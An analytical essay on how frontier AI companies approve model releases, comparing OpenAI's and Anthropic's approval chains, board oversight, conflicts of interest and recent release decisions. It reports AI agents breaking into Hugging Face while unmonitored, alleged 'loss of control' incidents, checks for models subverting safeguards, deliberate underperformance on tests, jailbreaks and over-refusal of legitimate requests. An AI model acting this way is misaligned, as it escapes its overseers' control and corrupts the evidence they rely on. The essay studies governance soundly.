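One argument for giving one person the final decision is that if a committee of advisers could stall a release indefinitely, nobody in particular would be responsible for the delay or for a bad launch. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and he chooses the people who advise him on risk.

### The power to delay a release

The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release, according to OpenAI's statements about the committee, including one published for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). The Preparedness Framework doesn't mention this power, but it gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

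In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set terms for OpenAI's restructuring that strengthened the committee's power over releases. The committee can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. It can therefore act on a disagreement with the framework itself, as well as with how the chief executive applies it.

The committee can use this power only if it hears about a problem before the launch. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released that month. It said the committee would receive regular reports on later models and meet representatives of the safety and security teams. The meetings matter because directors who hear only from the chief executive are unlikely to learn when his advisers disagree with him.

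The committee reviews OpenAI's assessments but does not have to approve them, so the company can launch a model if the committee does nothing. If the committee's consent were required, OpenAI would have to wait for it before launching. The present arrangement is faster, but directors must recognise a bad decision and act in time to stop it.

### What OpenAI has changed since August

OpenAI has changed much of its safety practice since promising in August 2026 to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but the published approval chain is still the one from April 2025. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new approach to safety cases.

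OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the most detailed account of the new practice. Staff evaluate the model and its safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The 2025 framework focused on the decision to release a model, with additional requirements before some kinds of internal use and for models rated Critical.

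OpenAI is less specific about who conducts the new reviews. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The word "may" could mean that the group now sees fewer important decisions, or only that there are many more reviews, most of them too minor to need senior staff. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a list of the decisions that must go to the group.

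The chief executive also has considerable power over the rules. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leadership decides, as with a release. OpenAI has a somewhat more formal process for its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations. Its lawyers oversee changes to that document, and it must present the important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary. It must also publish its reasons within 30 days. But the two boards receive these changes "for oversight", so it is unclear whether they must approve them. For details of who approves a deployment, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework.

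### Anthropic before and after version 3

Under version 2 of the RSP, from October 2024, Anthropic's staff wrote a Capability Report on a model and, if it needed stronger protections, a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the protections were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to give the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the reports and the comments they had received.

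The same two executives decide under the current version, but they base their decision on a periodic Risk Report. Under Anthropic's procedures, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

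After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Trust with their decisions and the internal comments. Under version 2, neither body could veto an ordinary release, but both would hear about it in advance. Now they may hear about it only after the launch, when a director worried by the report can no longer ask for a week's delay and would have to ask the company to withdraw a product that customers are already using.

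Anthropic also no longer has to write a full report for each release. If it publishes a Risk Report in August and finishes a new model in September, it can release the model without waiting for the next report. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of it. But the policy doesn't specify who approves that analysis, and it doesn't require Anthropic to show it to the board or the Trust first.

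Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain applicable for several months. This is sensible up to a point, because if a company releases a slightly improved model every few weeks, a new report each time would mostly repeat the last one. An overall assessment can also cover risks that come from several models together. The drawback is that the most elaborate approval procedure now applies to a report, while the procedure for an individual release is much less detailed.

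Requiring two signatures is better than requiring one only if the second person can refuse. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who won't sign, the second signature offers limited protection.

Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, but the board has to approve it after consulting the Trust, so the two of them cannot lower the company's written standards on their own when a model fails to meet them. The board can still change the standards, and in February 2026 it approved a rewrite that withdrew the pledge to pause.

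### The board and the Trust at Anthropic

Under the RSP, the board and the Trust can directly stop a decision about a model only by withholding approval from a Risk Report in which an argument about marginal risk plays a "major role". Such an argument holds that competitors would create the danger anyway, which is the most tempting excuse for management. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role, and the executives who write and approve the report have the first opportunity to describe its role as minor.

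On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request outside reviews and let the trustees approve the reviewers. It also promised them regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, so they may learn about a dangerous model well before they receive a finished report on it. The trustees can ask for a review of a single section, and the review can be public or private.

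The Trust's power to approve reviewers is useful because management, if it chose alone, could pick organisations that hoped for more work from Anthropic. Under the current policy, a reviewer's reputation and income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the Trust can reject a candidate it considers too close to Anthropic.

However, the outside review can come too late to influence the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report, and the executives will already have approved it by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs.

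Trustees who strongly oppose an ordinary release can object and ask for a review, but the RSP doesn't allow them to stop it. They have more power outside the RSP, because they can appoint a majority of the board, which could replace the chief executive. This gives management a reason to listen to them, but replacing the chief executive would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for next week.

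### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other companies have published much less about who decides. In February 2025 Google DeepMind gave three examples of bodies that might approve its plans for a model approaching a dangerous level: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Before the general release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, the company requires the "appropriate" governance body to find the safety case adequate. Outsiders can't tell from this which body approved a particular model.

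Meta's February 2025 framework gave the decision to a "leadership team" without identifying its members. The team could approve a model, ask for more information or require more safeguards.

Microsoft was more specific in its framework that month. The executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff have to send them a recommendation arguing that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. Microsoft did not name the executives.

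In August 2025 xAI wrote that it intended to appoint "risk owners", people responsible for particular dangers such as cyberattacks. It did not name any or describe a chain of approval for a release.

A company can identify the post responsible for approving a release without naming the person who holds it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. There is some justification for leaving out names, since people change jobs and a framework should outlast them. But when a company mentions only a "leadership team", outsiders can't check whether the right people made a decision, because there is no rule about who should make it.

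### The December 2025 assessment of frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, responds to them and governs the process. The governance criteria covered decision-making, including whether a company had assigned an owner to each major risk and had a procedure for deciding whether to proceed.

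The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 52%. The frameworks most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability levels at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

If a company has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk in advance, an executive who approves a release that exceeds it is breaking a rule. Where a company has set no such limit, the executive decides both how large the risk is and how much is acceptable, and it is very hard to show that the decision was wrong.

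A risk owner also does a different job from the person who signs a release. An owner of biological risk, for example, would follow that risk from test design to monitoring after launch, and would be accountable if a filter failed. At OpenAI the chief executive accepts all residual risks, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the whole policy. Neither company's framework assigns a separate owner to each risk, and these executives depend on other people to notice problems in a particular area.

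The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company that ignores its excellent procedure could outscore a careful company with a vague framework. The assessment also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the RSP, so its judgements of that policy don't apply to the current version.

### Approval before internal deployment

A company's own staff often use a model for weeks before any customer does, and they may give it access to code, computers and other models. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to assess an AI agent deployed only internally if the agent is a substantial advance on earlier systems.

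Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has extended its checks to the whole transition from research to practical use by employees. It monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. It relies more on the model's good behaviour at this stage than in a sealed test, because the model needs more access to help employees with real tasks.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly who gives this approval. If the 2025 framework covers the deployment, the chief executive or a delegate decides, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. For other internal uses, the November account requires a review but doesn't specify who must conduct it.

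At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about development and deployment. The RSP has no separate approval process for internal use, though the August Risk Report describes how the company reviews a model beforehand. The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use that model internally and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

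The 30 days begin when Anthropic concludes that a model is significantly riskier, not when employees start using it. If staff use a model for three weeks before the company reaches that conclusion, the analysis could appear more than seven weeks after the first use. The rule still prevents Anthropic from keeping such a model secret indefinitely, as long as the company recognises the risk.

Google DeepMind previously applied its safety case reviews to external launches. In September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. This presumably excludes employees using a chatbot to write emails, but it should include thousands of copies of a model working on the next model.

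Outsiders have also started to examine OpenAI's models before release. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months, partly to check whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use.

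This gives the assessors a much better view than a finished model and a two-week deadline would, but they report on the company's work rather than approve it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### How staff can report a breach or disagree

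Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. Without this rule, the officer, who approves releases, could investigate a complaint about one of those approvals.

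Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, keep a record of its findings and protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, so directors can notice a pattern of complaints that management has dismissed. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

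In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation, which it announced the next month. An employee who has seen only part of a decision may be reluctant to accuse colleagues of breaking the rules but willing to ask a question. Anthropic has also promised that its contracts will not prevent current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

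These channels are for breaches of the policy, so they don't cover an employee who thinks a release followed every rule and was still reckless. Anthropic staff can raise that kind of disagreement at least while a Risk Report is in preparation, by criticising the draft. The executives have to pass the internal feedback on to the board and the Trust. All regular staff also see the final report with at most minimal redactions, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

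At OpenAI, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or a concern about how the company is carrying it out. A concern need not involve a violation, so an employee could complain that the Safety Advisory Group had too little time to read a report. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to correct substantiated problems, but the framework doesn't include a promise to tell the board about them.

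Employees can also talk to the new outside assessors, but Apollo cannot publish anything based on these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. thezvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

The rule has some justification, since an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning in a meeting, and there are no minutes. Apollo may be unable to verify this without help from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in not confirming it. Readers might then learn that OpenAI had declined to attest to something without learning what it was.

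### Lapses in procedure

Anthropic published a list of its own lapses in October 2024, after the first year of the RSP. Besides the late tests, weak elicitation and missing safety margin described earlier, it had replaced the tasks used to test a model's autonomy without first updating the policy that specified them. Anthropic argued that the old wording was ambiguous and that the new tasks were better. It concluded that each lapse posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models, and that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

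Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing minor violations that outsiders would have had trouble discovering. But it responded in part by relaxing the rules it had broken, including those on the timing of tests and the safety margin. Both changes may have been justified, but if a company relaxes the rule after every violation, its rules will eventually stop constraining it.

Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. For example, they could find that a deployment went ahead without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, but it would not be their job to object if the officer had approved a dangerous one.

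OpenAI's most serious known lapse concerned a model it had not released. When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was not monitoring the model involved. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had based its precautions on its estimate of the model's ability, so they were too weak.

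OpenAI responded by monitoring its most capable models much more closely. Automated classifiers now check every token (a small piece of text) that a model processes, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of Astra's predecessors. It adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs. Because the requirement covers every model above a fixed level of ability, OpenAI no longer has to predict which of them will misbehave.

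California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. He also accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these allegations.

Requiring more signatures would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, or the months in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some of its traffic. In both cases, the people responsible for approving the company's precautions did not know a safeguard was missing, so they could have followed the procedure correctly and still been wrong. An approval chain can ensure that a responsible person considers the evidence, but someone also has to check that the safeguards are running after that person signs.

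## What a chief science officer contributes to the decision

A company's senior scientist may have authority to approve a release, interpret the test results, direct the research that produced the model, or do some combination of these. A scientist with no formal authority can still settle a decision if everyone relies on their reading of the evidence. If the scientist both directs the research and approves the release, they are partly judging their own work.

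At Anthropic, one person took on all three roles in October 2024. OpenAI's published rules do not give its chief scientist authority to approve a release.

### Kaplan's two posts

Jared Kaplan, a physicist with a doctorate from Harvard, was one of the seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*, he helped develop constitutional AI, the company's method of training models to follow a set of written principles. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper led by Kaplan and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters.

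GovAI notes that the post of Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of the RSP. McCandlish held it for the first year. Kaplan, already chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, while McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Anthropic was also recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling at the time, presumably because the officer had another demanding job.

The current officer is harder to identify. Mint still described Kaplan as chief science officer in October 2026, but Anthropic doesn't name the Responsible Scaling Officer in its current policy, and its online log of changes to the policy didn't mention a successor in entries up to May 2026. Kaplan is therefore probably still the Responsible Scaling Officer, but outsiders have to infer this, which is odd for a post with so much power over releases.

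Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the officer six duties:

- proposing updates to the policy when necessary
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
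- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

The officer also approves each Risk Report jointly with the chief executive. For a report on models past the research threshold, the officer can trigger the required outside review without the chief executive's agreement by judging that the redactions leave out too much.

The chief science officer has none of these duties, and the policy doesn't mention that post. If Kaplan stopped being Responsible Scaling Officer, he would no longer approve models but would keep his influence over research. Anthropic could appoint a lawyer or a former regulator instead, since the policy requires only "a designated member of staff". The officer doesn't need to be a scientist to handle complaints or review contracts, but does need to understand the evidence to approve models and interpret thresholds.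 That doesn't necessarily require helping to run the research.

The two jobs conflict most directly over resources. Testers need computing power and good researchers, and so do the teams training the next model. As Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan has to make sure the safety work gets enough of both, but as chief science officer he has an interest in the research that competes with it.

### Pachocki and the scientists at other companies

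When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the company named Jakub Pachocki among the staff experts who would work with the directors. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee that no longer included the staff experts. Its members became more independent of the people whose work they oversee, but they now have to ask for technical advice that experts on the committee used to provide.

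OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the chief scientist no role by title. Pachocki could still have a formal role if the leadership appointed him to the Safety Advisory Group, or if the chief executive delegated a final decision to him. But OpenAI doesn't name the group's members in the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether he has a formal role today. His informal influence is probably considerable, since the people deciding on a release depend on his researchers to explain what a model can do.

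The table shows the documented roles of senior scientists at five companies.

| Company | Scientist and post | Documented part in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | Became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, and so one of two people who approve Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | None by title in the April 2025 framework |
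| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist | Led the AGI Safety Council, one of three bodies that the company said in February 2025 might approve its plans for a model near a dangerous level |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, appointed chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in July 2025 | None by title in the February 2025 framework, which refers to a "leadership team" |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz, appointed chief scientific officer in 2020 | None by title in the February 2025 framework, which refers to executives responsible for AI governance |

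Legg's role was the closest to Kaplan's. But Legg led a council that might have reviewed a model, while Anthropic's officer has to sign. The other scientists may well be present when their companies make these decisions. Zhao, for example, could belong to Meta's leadership team. But it is hard to hold scientists responsible for a decision if no rule gives them a part in it.

### One ambiguous result, from the testers to the signature

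Somebody had to interpret the result of the crop-disease exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, because the two specialist teams scored only slightly higher than the three generalist teams. A clear win for the specialists would have suggested that the model couldn't replace rare expertise. Under Anthropic's rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer can intervene at several points between a result like this and the release.

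The officer could start by asking for more teams. There are ten ways to choose the top two of five teams, so even if specialists and generalists were equally good, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten by luck. Even the most reassuring result possible would therefore have been weak evidence. With five teams of each kind, there are 252 ways to choose the top five, so the specialists would take all five top places by luck only one time in 252. A scientist should notice this before the exercise begins, when adding teams is still easy.

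Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the officer require comprehensive tests at their own discretion, even if a model didn't otherwise need them. The current policy doesn't list this power among the officer's duties. The officer can still refuse to sign until more results arrive, but by then a launch date may be close, which makes it much harder to ask for another month of tests.

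Next, someone has to decide what the result means for the novel-weapons threshold. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The current policy has no such general rule, so an inconclusive result no longer has an automatic consequence, and more depends on how the officer interprets it.

The officer could also influence the recommendation, because nothing in the policy prevents him from joining the specialists who draft the Risk Report. For example, Kaplan might argue that the model's poor strategic judgement matters more than the narrow gap between the teams. He might be right, but he would later be approving a report that used his own argument. Junior biologists may also hesitate to disagree once he has given his opinion. It would be safer if the testers wrote down their own conclusion before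 hearing his.

Finally, the officer can approve the release, ask for tighter restrictions or refuse. The policy has no procedure for a deadlock with the chief executive, but a refusal from a co-founder would be awkward to override, particularly if the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust heard about it.

If Pachocki is a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, he could help order more tests, interpret the results and recommend a decision. He could refuse the release only if the chief executive had delegated the decision to him. Otherwise, he would have to persuade the chief executive like any other adviser.

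### The case for a scientist who signs

The best argument for giving a senior scientist the final say is that test results are easy to misread. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers failed to elicit it, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Someone who knows how the company trained the model has a better chance of telling which. Anthropic's staff, for instance, found Mythos 5.1 more useful than its score on a test of diagnosing engineering faults suggested. Someone who had never worked with the model would have trouble deciding whether to believe the score or the staff.

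The people above management at Anthropic may not be able to supply this knowledge. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a lot about bringing risky products to market, but neither man made his career in AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, few people in a chain of approval without a senior scientist could challenge the testers' methods.

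The chief science officer's standing among researchers also matters, because delaying a model means telling people who have worked on it for months to wait. They are more likely to accept this from a scientist they respect than from a compliance officer who can't understand their objections.

Kaplan is also unusually hard to intimidate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company's shares went on sale, describes a special share for an entity that belongs to its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Kaplan's vote counts as much as that of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. An ordinary risk officer who defies the chief executive may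 lose their career, whereas Kaplan could lose the post and still be very rich and hold a seventh of the founders' votes.

### The conflict of interest

Kaplan's wealth is also the most obvious objection to his role. He held 242,351,170 shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of his holding by about $242 million. If investors reacted to a delay by selling shares and the price fell, he could lose a great deal of money by ordering one.

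Amodei held 245,259,100 shares, about 1% more. A second signature helps protect against one person's mistake, but the two signers have almost the same financial interest in the release.

The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. This reduces the personal temptation, but the fifth that Kaplan would keep still gains or loses about $48 million with each dollar's change in the share price. He might also want a high share price so that he could do more good with the money.

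Shareholders have every reason to prevent disasters that customers and investors would notice, since these would ruin the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while other people could lose far more in a pandemic. Shareholders may therefore accept a small chance of catastrophe that the people exposed to it would refuse.

Anthropic excludes people with this kind of conflict when it chooses outside reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Neither Kaplan nor Amodei could meet these conditions. It would be unreasonable to expect a chief executive to own no shares in the company, but a Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't have to be a founder or a major shareholder.

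Kaplan would also be judging his own work. The argument that Anthropic's models are safe depends partly on how well their training works, and he helped develop one of the main training methods. He probably knows its weaknesses better than almost anyone, but people find it hard to be harsh about an idea that made their reputation.

The conflict is worse for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, the company's research succeeds when models do more of the work of building their successors. The Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to watch for the same development and slow the work down if it becomes dangerous, so a chief science officer who holds both posts has to treat one result as both progress and a possible danger.

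For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer prevent even its chief executive and most privileged technical staff from bypassing its rules on how employees may use its models. These controls are surely meant to restrain a chief science officer too. If he is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, he would oversee part of the system meant to monitor him.

The Trust is meant to check people with these interests, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees. Kaplan therefore belongs to a group that might be able to overrule one of the bodies overseeing his decisions. The founders are unlikely to do this over a single model, but the trustees have to consider the possibility in any serious confrontation.

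Kaplan also depends on the chief executive in less formal ways, despite his shares and his vote. The founders left OpenAI together and have run Anthropic together since. After years of shared decisions, a person may find it harder to refuse a close colleague than a boss. None of this is evidence that Kaplan has approved a model he should have refused, but a good arrangement shouldn't depend on his ability to ignore these pressures.

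### Three lines of defence

Banks and other companies that face serious safety or financial risks often separate these jobs through the "three lines of defence" model. The people who build and sell a product manage its daily risks. Risk and compliance specialists set standards for them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, so that managers can't suppress an unwelcome finding.

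In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggested how AI companies could use the three lines of defense model. He argued that it could reveal risks nobody was managing, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee executives.

At Anthropic, Kaplan has combined several jobs that the model separates. As chief science officer, he belongs with the people who build the product. Interpreting the policy and handling complaints about it is work for a risk specialist. Approving a release is a management decision, which risk specialists would normally challenge but not make. Anthropic's yearly compliance review resembles an audit, but it covers only procedure.

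At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does much of the work of risk specialists. But its members are leaders from across the company, so some of them may run the teams whose models they review. A conflict of interest can affect advice as well as approval decisions, and it is harder to notice if the advisers' names are secret.

The model has a mixed record. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those meant to restrain them. These findings support both sides of the argument about Kaplan. His two posts blur responsibilities, but if Anthropic replaced him with a junior compliance officer with little status, it would repeat the banks' mistake of giving too little status to the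 people responsible for restraint.

### What separation would cost

Anthropic could easily afford a full-time, independent officer. A more serious problem is that a new officer would depend on researchers to explain how they trained a model and what they left out of their tests, and researchers might be less open with someone whose job was to stop them.

But some of a chief scientist's advantage comes from access, not from having built the model. METR's staff hadn't built Anthropic's models, but they could dispute the company's reading of its own threshold after reading the private version of the August Risk Report. An officer with permanent access could raise such objections earlier and more often. However, METR relied on Anthropic's answers to its questions, so an independent officer would still need the scientists' cooperation.

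An independent review also takes time. If a company releases five models a year and an independent officer needs two weeks to review each one after the scientists have finished, the reviews would add ten weeks of delay a year. The officer could avoid much of this delay by following the tests from the beginning, but would then spend more time with the researchers and might gradually start to think like them.

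In a sensible arrangement, the chief science officer would write and sign an opinion on what the model can do and how reliable the tests are, and a separate officer would decide with the chief executive whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The board would appoint and dismiss the second officer with the Trust's consent, and that officer's pay wouldn't depend on the share price. If the officer rejected the scientist's opinion, or the chief executive overruled the officer, the board and the Trust would hear about it before the release.

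This arrangement would keep the scientist's expertise and give the second signature to someone with different interests. It would probably slow some releases, and the officer would occasionally block a model that the scientist had correctly judged safe. That might not be worthwhile for a minor update. The arrangement makes much more sense for a model near the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research, where a mistaken approval could do far more damage than a few weeks' delay.

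Anthropic could also take a smaller step without changing who signs. For models near those thresholds, it could ask a senior scientist who did not help build the model to write a second opinion, and send that opinion to the Trust before launch. OpenAI could start by publishing the names of the Safety Advisory Group's members and requiring them to declare which models they helped build.

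## Release decisions on record, 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly restricted, delayed or shelved several models because of safety concerns. They usually explained the concerns and their response, but seldom disclosed who made the decision or whether anyone objected, so outsiders mostly have to infer that from the rules.

### Claude Opus 4, released with stronger safeguards

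When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Under the rules then in force, the decision belonged to Amodei and Kaplan, and Kaplan explained it to TIME.

Anthropic had improved the separate AI systems that scan users' prompts and the model's answers, so that they could recognise the long series of specific questions a weapon-builder might ask. It removed users who kept trying to jailbreak the model and offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that switch off all of a model's safeguards at once. By the launch, one researcher had earned $25,000 for finding one, and Anthropic had patched it.

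Anthropic deliberately kept the filters narrow. It focused them on weapons that could cause something like a pandemic and accepted that they would not catch every request about less destructive weapons. A broader filter would have made the model less useful than its competitors.

Anthropic thought its security could stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing Opus 4, but not a determined state. This mattered less than it would for a more capable model, because the concern was that Opus 4 might help novices build weapons, and a state that can steal a model's weights probably already has weapons experts.

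Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4, though it could have gone back to weaker ones if further tests had shown that the model was less dangerous than it feared. The release decision was cautious, but the bioweapon filters, one of the safeguards that justified it, had a gap for about eleven months, starting in the month of the launch. Anthropic discovered the gap only later.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

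In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to publish a model's weights, Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek press report. The second delay lasted less than a month, and OpenAI published the model in early August.

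### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Amodei said that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful to make widely available yet. Anthropic was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to Mint, the company claimed that the model had already found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

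The news site Axios reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests new models for dangers, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands". This comparison may exaggerate the jump, because the first figure counts flaws already found and the second is an estimate of how many could be found. The more important change was that Mythos Preview could also write code to exploit the flaws, since a flaw is of little use to a criminal who can't exploit it.

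The RSP, which has no cyber threshold, did not require Anthropic to hold the model back. The company started Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally, giving selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The partners included Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike. Anthropic promised to cover the first $100 million of the cost, after which participants would pay five times as much as they did for Opus.

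Mint pointed out that Anthropic had built the model, run the tests and stood to gain if people thought the model was extraordinarily powerful. But Google joined as a partner even though it competes with Anthropic, which is decent evidence that the model was good at finding flaws. It is weaker evidence that a general release with filters would have been too dangerous, because the partners didn't have to decide that.

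According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later listed the delay of Mythos among decisions that had cost Anthropic a lot. The blogger agrees about the cost but thinks that in several of those cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to decide as it did. Limited releases were also becoming normal for this kind of model. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was preparing a similar release to a small group of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

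### How Mythos-class models reached the public

By June, Anthropic was offering models of this class more widely, with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. The US government then temporarily banned foreign users from both, a restriction separate from Anthropic's own release procedure.

Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders about two months' head start before the general release. After that, the public's protection depended on Fable's filters.

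On 1 September Anthropic replaced both versions with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company designed the update partly to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that was too quick to refuse legitimate requests. Such complaints push a company towards looser safeguards after a launch, because customers notice when a model refuses to help them, while the attacks that a filter prevents draw no complaints. Anthropic had also released version 5.2 by mid-November.

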